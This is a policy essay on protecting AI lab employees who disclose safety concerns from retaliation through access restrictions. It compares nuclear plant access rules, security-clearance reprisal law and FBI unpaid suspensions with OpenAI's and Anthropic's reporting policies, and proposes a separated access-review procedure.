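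The law on searching employees' phones depends on where they work and what they agreed to, so the company needs legal advice before asking to search one. Employees who consent may not do so freely. Balesni, Korbak and Wang unlocked their phones for OpenAI's investigators during a leak inquiry, and an employee in that position may reasonably think she would lose her job if she refused. Refusal is also poor evidence of guilt, because an honest person may want to protect her medical records, her family or a colleague who confided in her.

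If the company still thinks it needs something from the employee's phone, it can ask to see one named conversation from a stated period. It can have someone outside the security team read the conversation with her present, and give her a written note of what that person looked at. Looking through the whole phone would turn a question about one leak into a search for anything that might count against her. The company would also need to make the same request of every colleague to whom the same reason applies.

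#### Disappearing messages

According to Hindustan Times, Balesni and Korbak say that one reason OpenAI's leaders gave for dismissing them was their use of disappearing messages. Such messages show that the people in a chat did not want a permanent copy, but not what the chat contained. They don't even show who chose the setting, because either person in a Signal conversation can switch on the timer.

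The more honest people use disappearing messages, the weaker the setting is as evidence of a leak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 people had seen a leaked design and one of them leaked it. Before the company knows anything else, each has a 5% chance of being the leaker. If 80% of leakers use the setting and 40% of honest researchers do, it is twice as common among leakers, and a researcher who uses it has about a 10% chance of being the leaker. That might justify asking her another question, but she is still probably innocent. If nearly everyone in Silicon Valley uses the setting, as Korbak suggests, it is almost no evidence at all.

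The date an employee turned on a disappearing-message timer can be far more revealing than the fact that she uses one. A timer that has run since the previous year is consistent with a habit of caution. If she sets one the day after the company tells her to preserve her messages for an inquiry, she has broken a clear instruction and may have destroyed evidence. The company still won't know whether the lost messages contained secrets, but it has a reason for concern that would apply equally to someone who had never complained.

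Using an unapproved app for work can also be a breach of policy in its own right. The company may enforce that policy against a discloser if it enforces it against others. It should then say that it is enforcing its messaging policy, because a breach of that policy does not prove a leak. A restriction meant to stop leaks needs some evidence that secrets left the company or were about to.

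## How nuclear regulation and security-clearance rules separate access from disclosure

Nuclear power plants and US government agencies have strictly controlled access for decades while relying on the people they let in to report danger. Neither system lets a worker keep her access just because she has complained. Each has one set of rules on whether she is trustworthy enough to have access and another on whether someone took it away to punish her. The written clearance rules look much like the nuclear ones, but some FBI employees went without pay for more than a year under them before they had any right to a review outside the bureau.

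### Access to a nuclear plant

A worker with unescorted access can enter a plant's protected area, or the vital areas inside it, without a guard beside her. According to *Access Authorization*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US nuclear plants, the agency warned plants about access within three days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It later ordered them to tighten control over who came in and how they moved around the site.

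The main rule is 10 CFR 73.56. Its current text, in eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, covers even people who may never enter the plant but whose duties let them affect its safety or security electronically. Those people are the closest equivalent to a researcher who can access a training cluster from home.

A nuclear plant's operator needs "high assurance" that a person is trustworthy and reliable before granting them access. It checks the person's identity, criminal record, credit history and last three years of employment, and speaks to referees outside their family. A psychologist or psychiatrist assesses them with a standardised test. The person has to consent to these checks, and may see and correct the information the operator collects. A reviewing official at the company then decides whether to grant access.

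The checks continue for as long as a worker has access. Her supervisor reviews her every year, and the operator repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for jobs such as network administrator. A manager must also approve the list of people allowed into vital areas at least every 31 days, and only people who still need to enter a particular area for their work may stay on the list for it.

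Everyone in the programme must report questionable behaviour by colleagues to the reviewing official. If a report gives the official reason to doubt someone's trustworthiness, he must withdraw or terminate that person's access while he investigates. He can't keep the access in place and monitor the person more closely. A resentful manager could exploit this rule by reporting the engineer who had reported him. The official might recognise the retaliation, but the engineer would be barred from the plant while the official decided.

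The consequences depend on whether the loss of access is temporary. A worker may, for example, lose access while the official considers an arrest that she has reported. If the review ends in her favour, she doesn't have to disclose that loss of access when she applies to another plant. But if her access is terminated unfavourably, every other plant must keep her out, even under escort, until she has gone through the whole initial process again.

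When an operator denies access or terminates it unfavourably, it must tell the worker the grounds and let her add information. If the decision could harm her employment, she may ask for an impartial and independent internal review. She can also request the information behind the decision, though the operator may remove the names of its sources. She has no access while the review runs. The paragraph on reviews sets no deadline and does not mention pay. It also covers only denials and unfavourable terminations, so a worker whose access is temporarily withdrawn apparently cannot ask for a review until the official reaches a final decision.

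### Protection for nuclear workers who raise concerns

A separate rule, section 50.7, forbids an operator from discriminating against a worker for reporting a possible safety violation to the company or the NRC, refusing to take part in one, or testifying about one. Discrimination includes dismissal and worse pay or conditions.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), protected activity, such as reporting a safety concern, "does not automatically render him or her immune from discharge or discipline" for legitimate reasons. The parallel rule for plants with a newer type of licence has the same wording (eCFR). An operator can therefore withdraw an engineer's access for bringing a gun to work even if he has reported a cracked pipe, but not because his report was embarrassing. This is the principle of equal treatment, with the addition that the operator's own account of its motives is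 not final.

Investigators from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can interview staff and examine records, and if they find discrimination against a whistleblower, the NRC can fine the operator or take action against its licence. The NRC's *Clarification of NRC Civil Penalty Authority Over Contractors and Subcontractors* (2007) extended these fines to contractors that discriminate. The fines go to the government, so a worker who wants her job or lost wages back has to complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, under burdens of proof much like those for other whistleblowers.

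The regulator can also act before it has proved retaliation against anyone. If interviews suggest that staff are afraid to raise concerns, it can send the operator a "chilled work environment" letter to ask how the company will address the problem. This deals with staff's fear directly, whereas a retaliation case deals with it only through one person's treatment.

In March 2016 the NRC sent a letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, after concluding that reactor operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns. Part of the background was a reactor start-up in November 2015, which people outside the control room had allegedly pressured the operators to continue. In November 2020 the NRC proposed fines of about $900,000 over the start-up and related inaccurate information. The dispute was about pressure at work, not site access, but it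 shows that a letter can come much sooner than a fine. The NRC proposed the fines five years after the start-up, which would be too late to help someone who had lost her access in the first week. It sent the letter a little over four months after the start-up, without having to wait for the outcome of anyone's claim.

### Why courts rarely review clearance decisions

A security clearance is the government's decision that someone may see classified information. The leading case on challenges to clearance decisions is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' complaints about such dismissals.

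The Supreme Court held that the board could review whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but not whether the Navy was right to consider Egan a risk. Deciding who might misuse secrets requires a prediction, and the judges thought the officials responsible for the secrets should make that prediction and decide how much risk to accept. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's memorandum *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Practices and Procedures* (2026) quotes the court's statement that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance".

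Courts have mostly declined to review the merits of clearance decisions since then. They may hear a complaint that an agency ignored its own procedures, and perhaps one that it violated the Constitution. Critics of this restraint argue that retaliation claims are different, because the judge has to decide why an official acted, not whether the employee is a security risk. Judges routinely decide questions of motive in ordinary employment cases. The objection is strong, although an agency can make motive hard to separate from risk by saying that its reasons are secret.

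Courts give a private AI developer no such deference when it locks a researcher's account. But some developers do classified work for the government. If a researcher needs a clearance for that work and the government revokes it, *Egan* would probably bar her from challenging the merits of that decision in court, even if her employer's complaint started the process.

### The bans on clearance reprisals

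President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information*, in 2012. It forbids officials to retaliate for a protected disclosure by taking or threatening any action against someone's eligibility for access to classified information.

The employee first goes to her own agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence from management. He can recommend that the agency reconsider her access and return her to the position she would have had. If that fails, she can request a panel of three inspectors general, none from her own agency. The inspector general of the intelligence community decides whether to convene the panel, which then has 180 days to finish. The panel can also only make recommendations, but the head of the agency must report within 90 days what he has done about them. If he doesn't, the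 Director of National Intelligence has to tell the president. The employee can't enforce any of this in court.

In July 2014, Congress banned retaliation through security-clearance decisions (50 U.S.C. § 3341(j)). The ban covers lawful disclosures to supervisors and inspectors general about illegal conduct, or about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Some of its provisions would suit AI safety staff well. A disclosure counts even if the employee made it orally, off duty, to someone who took part in the wrongdoing, or in the normal course of her duties. Without the last of these provisions, an employer could argue that a safety researcher who reports a danger is only doing her job and so isn't protected.

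The statute also directs agencies to let employees who allege reprisal keep their government jobs during an appeal, as far as practicable. But if an agency suspends a clearance to investigate, the employee can't appeal for a year. The head of the agency can extend that period by certifying that a longer suspension is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security.

A Navy case shows that a right of reply can help undo a reprisal. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that a Navy official had recommended revoking a man's access to classified information as a reprisal for his protected communications. The Defense Department's central adjudication office at first followed her recommendation, which contained inaccuracies, and revoked his access. Giving the decision to a separate office did not protect him by itself, because that office relied on what the official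 told it. The office restored his access because he was able to submit a rebuttal.

### FBI employees suspended without pay

In May 2024 Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, warned that the department was not following the statute. His office's memorandum, *Notification of Concerns Regarding the Department of Justice's Compliance with Whistleblower Protections* (2024), arose from complaints by employees who said their clearances had been suspended in retaliation for whistleblowing.

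Everyone at the FBI must hold a top-secret clearance, so when the bureau suspended one employee's clearance, it also suspended her indefinitely without pay and barred her from its buildings. The clearance suspension was meant to protect secrets during an investigation, but while it lasted, it harmed her as much as a dismissal would have.

Suspensions often lasted a very long time. The FBI gave Horowitz figures for 106 employees whose clearances it had suspended for six months or more during the previous five years. On average, 527 days passed before the bureau revoked or restored the clearance or the employee left. That average excludes suspensions that ended within six months, but it also excludes the time employees spent contesting a revocation afterwards. In one case, the FBI took about 15 months to revoke a man's clearance and another four to give him the information behind its decision.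 He asked the bureau to reconsider and was still waiting when Horowitz wrote, more than two years after his pay had stopped.

Such employees had no way to complain of retaliation while they waited. The department's policy let them go to the inspector general only after a final decision to revoke their clearances, although the statute allows an appeal once a suspension has lasted a year. Any delay in the FBI's decision therefore also delayed outside review. The policy required monthly reports on every suspension longer than 90 days, but the FBI admitted that it had not been sending them. It had apparently stopped during the pandemic.

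Horowitz pointed out that a manager who wanted an employee to resign could have her clearance suspended, knowing that she would lose her salary and might wait years for a decision. He did not say that this had happened in any particular case.

He recommended that the department:

- let employees bring a retaliation claim to his office once a suspension or review had lasted more than a year;
- tell them in writing that they could;
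- give those who claimed retaliation a chance to keep their employment during the investigation, where practicable;
- check the monthly reports to see whether its agencies were resolving cases quickly.

The FBI replied that it would struggle to find alternatives to unpaid suspension. The Drug Enforcement Administration argued that people on unpaid suspension still had their government jobs. That is formally true, but few people can go two years without a salary. Horowitz answered that agencies should look for an alternative each time and, if they found none, record why. The department accepted all four recommendations.

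#### What changed afterwards

The Department of Justice moved quickly at first. It told Senator Grassley in a letter that it had issued interim guidance on 7 June 2024. The guidance required the department's agencies to tell suspended employees about the appeal, look for posts that did not require a clearance, and justify in writing any indefinite suspension longer than six months.

The statute requires an agency to correct a reprisal once the inspector general has found one. *Whistleblower Protection* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that the department's policy did not fully reflect this requirement. The FBI acknowledged that it had followed the policy. The department fixed the policy's wording in January 2025, and in November 2025 the FBI added the right to an inspector general's review to its mandatory training.

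GAO also counted only four FBI employees who alleged retaliation through a clearance or access decision between 2018 and 2023. That is a small number compared with 106 long suspensions, although most of those suspensions probably had nothing to do with whistleblowing. The training had never mentioned that employees could have such allegations reviewed, so the low number may reflect what employees knew as much as how the bureau treated them.

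A companion GAO report estimated that investigating offices missed the 15-day deadline for contacting FBI complainants in 46% of the retaliation complaints closed from 2018 to 2022. By January 2026, one of those offices reported meeting the deadline in 92% of the cases opened in fiscal year 2025.

Even under the reforms, a suspended employee must wait a year to appeal, because Congress wrote that period into the statute. She is paid during that year only if the FBI can find her other work.

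#### Marcus Allen and the settlements

Marcus Allen, an FBI staff operations specialist, lost his clearance and his pay in early 2022 after he sent colleagues material that questioned official accounts of the attack on the US Capitol. He called himself a whistleblower and testified to Congress in 2023. The bureau restored his clearance on 31 May 2024, three weeks after the inspector general's memorandum. Whistleblower Network News' *FBI Reinstates Security Clearance of Agent Who Testified Before Congress* quotes a letter in which an FBI official wrote that the original security concerns had been investigated and "sufficiently mitigated", but did not say that the suspension had been wrong.

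Allen's lawyers describe the terms in Empower Oversight's *FBI Whistleblower Settlements* (2025). The bureau agreed to restore his full pay and benefits for the whole period. He also regained his clearance, but according to a press release from Empower Oversight, he had to resign from the job he needed it for, and nearly a year later the FBI had still not paid him in full.

After the change of administration in 2025, the department settled with more of the suspended employees. In August, FBI director Kash Patel announced agreements with ten people he called whistleblowers, involving back pay, clearances and reinstatement (The Washington Times, 2025). Rapid City Post's *FBI agents who had accused bureau of politicization during Biden administration* says three were returning to duty and others could retire voluntarily. Empower Oversight counts more than 12 years of suspension among them.

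*US Justice Department paid millions to FBI agents suspended for misconduct* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the payments "political handouts" for people who had broken their duties. He said the department had settled several claims before any court or internal appeal had fully considered them. One of the agents' lawyers compared Raskin's letter to a toddler's tantrum.

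No neutral body decided most of these cases on the evidence, so no one can say how many of the suspensions were retaliatory. Officials in one administration treated the employees as security risks, while officials in the next treated them as victims. A prompt independent review might have found that some were security risks and others were victims. It would also have helped an honest whistleblower more than a settlement that depended on the outcome of an election.

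#### Questions about opinions

The inspector general's 2026 memorandum covers the interviews FBI security investigators conduct before a clearance decision. Investigators asked witnesses whether an employee who entered a restricted area near the Capitol had voiced support for President Trump or objected to Covid vaccination. For another case, they prepared a question about why someone had returned to the Catholic church.

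The problem does not seem to have been common. The FBI's own review of 1,216 investigations found 22 that might have included questions unrelated to the security guidelines. But the memorandum warns that such questions can affect how employees think the bureau judges them. It recommends special training, higher-level approval before the FBI opens an investigation likely to touch on protected opinions, and legal advice on the questions. It does not rule out all questions about beliefs. If an employee committed a crime at one rally, investigators may ask about other rallies where crimes took place, but not about every rally he has attended.

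A security team at an AI lab could easily make the same mistake. If the team suspected a researcher of sending an architecture document outside the lab and asked her whether she wants AI development to slow down, she would reasonably conclude that it was investigating her views.

### The two systems compared

| | Nuclear site access | Clearance at the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The operator's reviewing official | The head of the security division; more senior FBI leaders have no role |
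| Written reasons | The operator must give its grounds for a denial or unfavourable termination, and supply the information behind it on written request | The employee can ask for the information behind a revocation, but one waited four months for it |
| Time limit | None stated for the internal review | No overall limit; written justification after six months, under the 2024 guidance |
| Outside review | The NRC and the Department of Labor, if the worker alleges discrimination | The inspector general, after a year if the clearance is only suspended, then possibly a panel of three; courts rarely |
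| Pay meanwhile | Not covered by the access rule | Usually stopped, unless the FBI finds other work |

Both systems are weakest on temporary measures. A final decision comes with reasons and a right of review, but a suspension "pending investigation" comes with neither at first, even though its immediate effect on the employee may be the same. Officials who are in a hurry or have a bad motive will tend to prefer the suspension.

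### What an AI developer could copy

AI developers could easily adopt most of the useful features of these systems. A developer could appoint a reviewing official who understands security and is outside the discloser's chain of management. It could tell the discloser the grounds for any restriction and invite a response, even for temporary restrictions, where the nuclear rule doesn't specify either step. The Navy case suggests that this would correct some mistakes. When explaining a restriction, the developer would sometimes have to leave out details that could help a thief or identify a source, as nuclear operators do.

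The 31-day list may be the most valuable of these measures. If managers had to reapprove access to weights and incident logs every month, a routine removal after a disclosure would look less suspicious, and fewer forgotten permissions would build up. A manager could still deliberately leave a critic off the list, so someone else would need to see who had been dropped and why.

Keeping pay separate from access should be easier for an AI lab than for the FBI. The bureau requires a clearance for every job, but many people at a lab never work with the model weights, so the lab could give a restricted researcher other work. Even if it sent her home, a few months' salary would be a small expense for the company. Continuing to pay her and letting her shares vest would remove much of the harm that made the FBI's suspensions open to abuse.

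The developer could also copy the statute's definition of a disclosure, so that a report counts whether or not reporting is part of the researcher's job. It shouldn't copy the one-year wait, which was designed for background investigations into people with access to state secrets. A wait that long would make most appeals pointless at a company that replaces its best models every few months.

### What depends on a regulator

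An AI company can't create a regulator through its own policies. The NRC can question a plant operator's staff without the operator's consent, and the operator needs a licence to run the plant. No authority has comparable power over US AI developers. A company could hire an outside reviewer, but it would choose the reviewer, pay the fee and decide whether to renew the contract. If the company rejected the reviewer's findings, the employee who made the disclosure would have to go to a court or agency, and could do so only if a whistleblower law covered her.

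A company could more easily imitate the inspectors general, because they work inside the organisation they examine and can often only recommend changes. But an agency head who ignores them may have to explain why to the president or Congress. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the president or Congress is the board, which may be a good check on a security manager but a poor one on a chief executive who chose most of its members.

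A chilled work environment letter would also be hard to reproduce. A developer can survey its own safety staff and could let an outside body publish the results. But it would then have to give that body the names of people to interview and accept publication when the results embarrassed it most. A regulator can get the names and publish the results without the company's agreement.

Nuclear plants share information about workers and exclude anyone whom another plant has found untrustworthy. This makes sense where every operator follows the same federal rule and workers can complain to the NRC about its misuse, but it would be dangerous without a regulator. If AI developers exchanged lists of researchers whose access they had withdrawn, a researcher who disclosed a safety concern could be shut out of every major lab on the word of the managers she had reported.

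## Who decides at an AI lab, and what company policies say

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to retaliate against staff who report safety problems. But neither OpenAI's policy on raising concerns nor Anthropic's main safety policy specifies who decides whether a staff member who reports a problem keeps her access. The security team or her managers probably decide, and those managers may be the people she has complained about.

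Employees may also find these promises hard to enforce. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates no legal rights unless the company expressly grants them, and that US technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. The policies still matter because staff rely on them when deciding whom to tell about a concern, and outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its promises.

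### OpenAI's two procedures

The 12 January version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) divides employees' reports into two kinds. "Misconduct" mainly means breaking the law or company policy. An "AI safety concern" is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The policy also covers contractors.

Someone reporting misconduct at OpenAI can go to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the Global Security Investigations team or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. After a check for conflicts of interest, one of its investigation teams (typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal) gathers the facts. The investigator then agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI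 may notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion with colleagues, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance and subject experts then check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review and says it is not a formal investigation.

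The letter from the researcher who told her board that managers had ignored a published safety framework could fall under either procedure. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, as an example of a safety concern, but it counts intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. If Compliance treats her letter as a safety concern, it will ask whether the right people made the decision, while a misconduct report will lead to an investigation of what the decision-makers did. She should therefore say that the breach was deliberate if she has grounds to think so.

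OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action taken against someone for using the policy or meant to discourage people from raising concerns. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and isolation. It does not mention loss of access, although a researcher who tests models would have fewer responsibilities without access to them. Between 30 and 45 days after some investigations close, OpenAI may also ask people whether they have suffered retaliation, but a researcher who lost access on the first day would need to be asked much sooner.

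The policy provides for temporary measures only in an appendix for India, which allows someone who complains of sexual harassment to ask for leave or a different reporting line during the inquiry. OpenAI could offer the same choice to staff who disclose safety concerns. A researcher might well prefer to keep her access and work under another manager while the company examines her complaint.

#### Security's several roles

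OpenAI's list of misconduct includes improper system access, using unauthorised communication channels and taking documents outside its IT systems, unless the law protects doing so. Its security staff can therefore receive a complaint, investigate it and investigate the person who made it. According to Hindustan Times, the global security investigations team ran the leak inquiry that preceded the dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang. If an employee takes a complaint to that team, the same people may later ask to see her phone.

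OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report. But a conflict may not arise until later, when the team already handling someone's complaint gets an alert about that person's account.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy, it said that it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements still forbid staff from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. Staff may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. OpenAI does not list private safety organisations alongside these authorities, so staff need permission from another source to speak to them.

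### Anthropic's reports to the board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

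Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to document both the report and what it finds. It updates the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. This commitment is firmer than OpenAI's, which lets staff below the board decide whether most reports reach the board.

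The arrangement is somewhat weaker because the officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models. A complaint that Anthropic released a model too early may therefore concern a decision the officer approved, even if it doesn't mention the officer. Whoever receives it would have to notice the connection before bringing in a board member.

The channel also has a narrow scope. AIWI notes that Anthropic's separate policy on these reports covers only breaches of the scaling framework and leaves other wrongdoing to policies the company had not published. Outside evaluators seem able to use the channel. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists two other routes for employees, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

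In the scaling policy, Anthropic promises protection from retaliation for people who make reports, but does not define retaliation or mention their access. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

Anthropic plans to gather logs of all critical AI development work and have AI analyse them, partly for "concerning behavior by insiders". This is one of its measures for models that could automate AI research. Such a system might catch a thief whom a human analyst would miss, but it might also reveal who made an anonymous complaint by showing who opened the cited records just before it arrived. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to keep the complaint out of the analysis and forbid anyone to use the system to find out who wrote it.

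| | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, safety concern | Anthropic, breach of scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main channels | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, Security, anonymous hotline | Ordinary discussion, Compliance, anonymous hotline | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; anonymous reports possible |
| Who investigates | Typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal | Compliance and subject experts, without a formal investigation | The officer addresses reports; no separate investigator named |
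| Is the board told? | Possibly, if the allegations are serious | Possibly, through its safety committee | Every quarter, and promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk |
| Discloser's access | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about the other three companies. xAI appears to have answered in the Future of Life Institute's survey *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that it has a policy but does not publish it. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also records in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) that Anthropic had no public policy yet, though it planned to share more. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written before Anthropic published its policy, describes OpenAI as the only major company that had published one.

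Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have published policies since then. If they have not, an outsider cannot tell who would investigate a complaint at these companies, whether their boards would hear of it, or whether a company had followed its own rules when it restricted a discloser's access.

Transformer also reports a call for companies to publish how often staff use internal channels and what happens to their reports. OpenAI had not committed to this. Such figures would help researchers test AIWI's suggestion that raising a concern inside the company may increase the risk of retaliation. AIWI cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But if nearly everyone reports internally first, internal whistleblowers would make up most of these cases even if their risk were no higher. To compare the risks,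 researchers need to know how many people reported by each route without retaliation. A lab could also publish how many staff lost access within, say, six months of making a disclosure.

### What California and the EU require

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Some of these protections became law anyway.

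California's SB 53 requires an internal channel that staff can use anonymously, with reports to the company's officers and directors. If a disclosure falls under the law, a compliance officer can't decide to keep it from the board. This is an improvement on a policy under which the company "may" inform a committee. But directors who learn about a disclosure won't necessarily learn what happened to the discloser. A board could ask for the same report to cover this, including any change to the discloser's access and who approved it.

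Anonymity gives a discloser some protection from retaliation, because a manager who does not know who complained cannot single that person out. It also makes retaliation harder to prove, since an employer can say it did not know who made the report.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers both security and non-retaliation in its chapter on safety and security. Locking an employee's account can raise both issues, so a developer that has signed the code shouldn't leave them to two departments as separate matters. The code also expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Companies have therefore had to work out their own rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

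### What staff may tell an assessor

Lab employees could once assume that they had to keep confidential information inside the company unless the law protected a disclosure or the company had approved it. Anthropic partly reversed this rule in October 2026, when it encouraged staff to share information with METR's embedded team, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An engineer who describes an unreleased model's failures to that team is now doing what her employer encouraged, though in August the same conversation might have breached her contract.

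Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture creates a problem for staff who want to disclose safety concerns. At OpenAI, Balesni worried that new architectures would hide how models reason. An Anthropic researcher with the same worry could show METR that a model writes down less of its reasoning, but she would not be allowed to explain the design that causes this. If she did, the security team would have a real breach to investigate, even though she acted for safety reasons. She would need a way to ask Anthropic for permission to share the design without going through the team that built it.

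The companies and their assessors have disagreed about such terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

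OpenAI allowed much less in its summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August to test how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose the redactions.

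If an engineer had told the two researchers about a weakness and the public summary had not mentioned it, she could not have known whether the researchers had left it out as unimportant or OpenAI had removed it from the summary. If she believed OpenAI was hiding it, she would have had a stronger reason to contact someone outside the arrangement.

OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo is better in this respect. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An employee who wants to report a broken commitment may therefore be approved to talk to an assessor whose project does not cover her complaint.

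The October dismissals came while these rules were changing. Koch and his co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. OpenAI says the dismissed staff's misconduct went further. A lab could avoid many such disputes by keeping a dated list of its evaluators, the subjects staff may discuss with each of them, and who can approve exceptions. Security should judge a conversation by the rules in force when it took place.

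### A separated decision

A company can reduce the conflicts in its procedure by dividing the access decision among people who know different things. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established standard.

1. An intake officer in Compliance or Legal receives the disclosure, records the time and has the relevant records preserved. He gives the discloser's name to an independent reviewer, but not to the security team.
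2. He lists the executives whose conduct the disclosure questions. These executives see neither the disclosure file nor the security file. They may not choose the reviewer or tell the security team how to treat the discloser.
3. The security team looks only at conduct, such as file transfers or the use of someone else's password. If it wants to restrict anyone's privileged access, it writes down the evidence, the harm it fears, the measure it proposes and how it handled similar cases.
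4. The reviewer, who works in neither team, checks every proposed restriction against the intake officer's list. If the person is not on the list, security can go ahead. If she is, the reviewer reads both files and must approve the restriction before it takes effect, except in an emergency.

The reviewer has to see every proposal to restrict someone's access, because otherwise the security team would need to know who had made disclosures to know which proposals to send for approval. Suppose a lab restricts 60 people's access in a year and three of them have made disclosures. The reviewer would do 57 quick checks and three full reviews. If only the full reviews caused a delay, security could guess who the disclosers were. The reviewer should therefore also read some of the other files in full, chosen at random.

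#### What the reviewer does with the disclosure

Security staff who don't know about a disclosure may also miss innocent explanations for what they see. For example, an analyst might see that a researcher exported 12 incident records late at night and reasonably suspect a leak. The reviewer can see that she attached the same 12 records to her letter to the board, so he can refuse to restrict her access and tell security only that the export had an authorised purpose.

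The reviewer knows about both the disclosure and the security evidence, so he could retaliate himself. The company can limit this risk by letting him use the disclosure to reject, narrow or shorten a restriction, but never to add one or make it harsher. For example, he could approve a two-day export block only if the evidence of the discloser's conduct justified it on its own.

He should also ask why security examined this person and look at the underlying records himself. A reviewer who reads only the security team's summary could easily repeat the mistake in the Navy clearance case, where a separate office trusted an official's inaccurate account. If there is time, he should hear from the discloser before he decides. He should give his reasons in writing.

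#### What still has to reach security

Some disclosures, such as Aschenbrenner's memo, are about security, and the security team needs to know about the weaknesses they describe. The intake officer can pass on the technical problem without the author's name or the criticism of managers. This may not hide the author's identity if only a few people understand the system, but it is better than leaving the weakness unfixed.

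Preserving evidence can also reveal who made the disclosure. If the intake officer asks an engineer to save three particular log entries, the engineer will know what the complaint is about. A request to preserve the whole log for the past quarter reveals less. At a lab with many systems, the officer may need standing authority to copy the logs himself.

When a disclosure is anonymous, the reviewer has no name to look for. OpenAI's Integrity Line lets the company exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, and a system like that could also issue a receipt. A researcher who later lost access could show the reviewer this receipt and ask for a full review. She would have to reveal her identity to the reviewer, but not to her managers.

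### Where the separation breaks down

#### Small teams

At a company with 40 employees, the security team may be two people who know the discloser personally. Even at a large lab, a file quoted in a complaint may point to the person who wrote the complaint. Some disclosers speak openly, as Balesni, Korbak and Wang did, so the company can't assume that its security staff don't know their views.

In these cases, the company should record who already knew and when. It would be much worse to claim that security knew nothing and then have a chat message prove otherwise in court. The company could also send the employee's activity records, with her name removed, to an analyst at an outside firm and ask what he would recommend for any employee who had done the same. He might still guess who she was from the files, but he would have no working relationship with her or her managers.

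#### Emergencies

If someone is copying model weights to an outside server, the security team has to stop the transfer and, if necessary, lock the account without waiting for a reviewer. It must then send the reviewer the case file immediately. The emergency lock should end after a short period fixed in advance unless the reviewer approves it.

Security staff might describe ordinary cases as emergencies to avoid the review. The reviewer can check for this by comparing how often they use the emergency exception for disclosers and for other employees. If they had used it in 10 of 57 cases involving other employees but in all three involving disclosers, the difference could be chance, with only three cases, but the reviewer would still have good reason to read those three files closely.

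#### A reviewer who reports to the chief executive

A reviewer outside Security and Compliance may still depend on the chief executive for salary and promotion. That reviewer can probably be fair about a complaint against a middle manager. But if the complaint is that the chief executive ignored a warning in order to release a model on time, the reviewer has an obvious reason to approve the access restriction.

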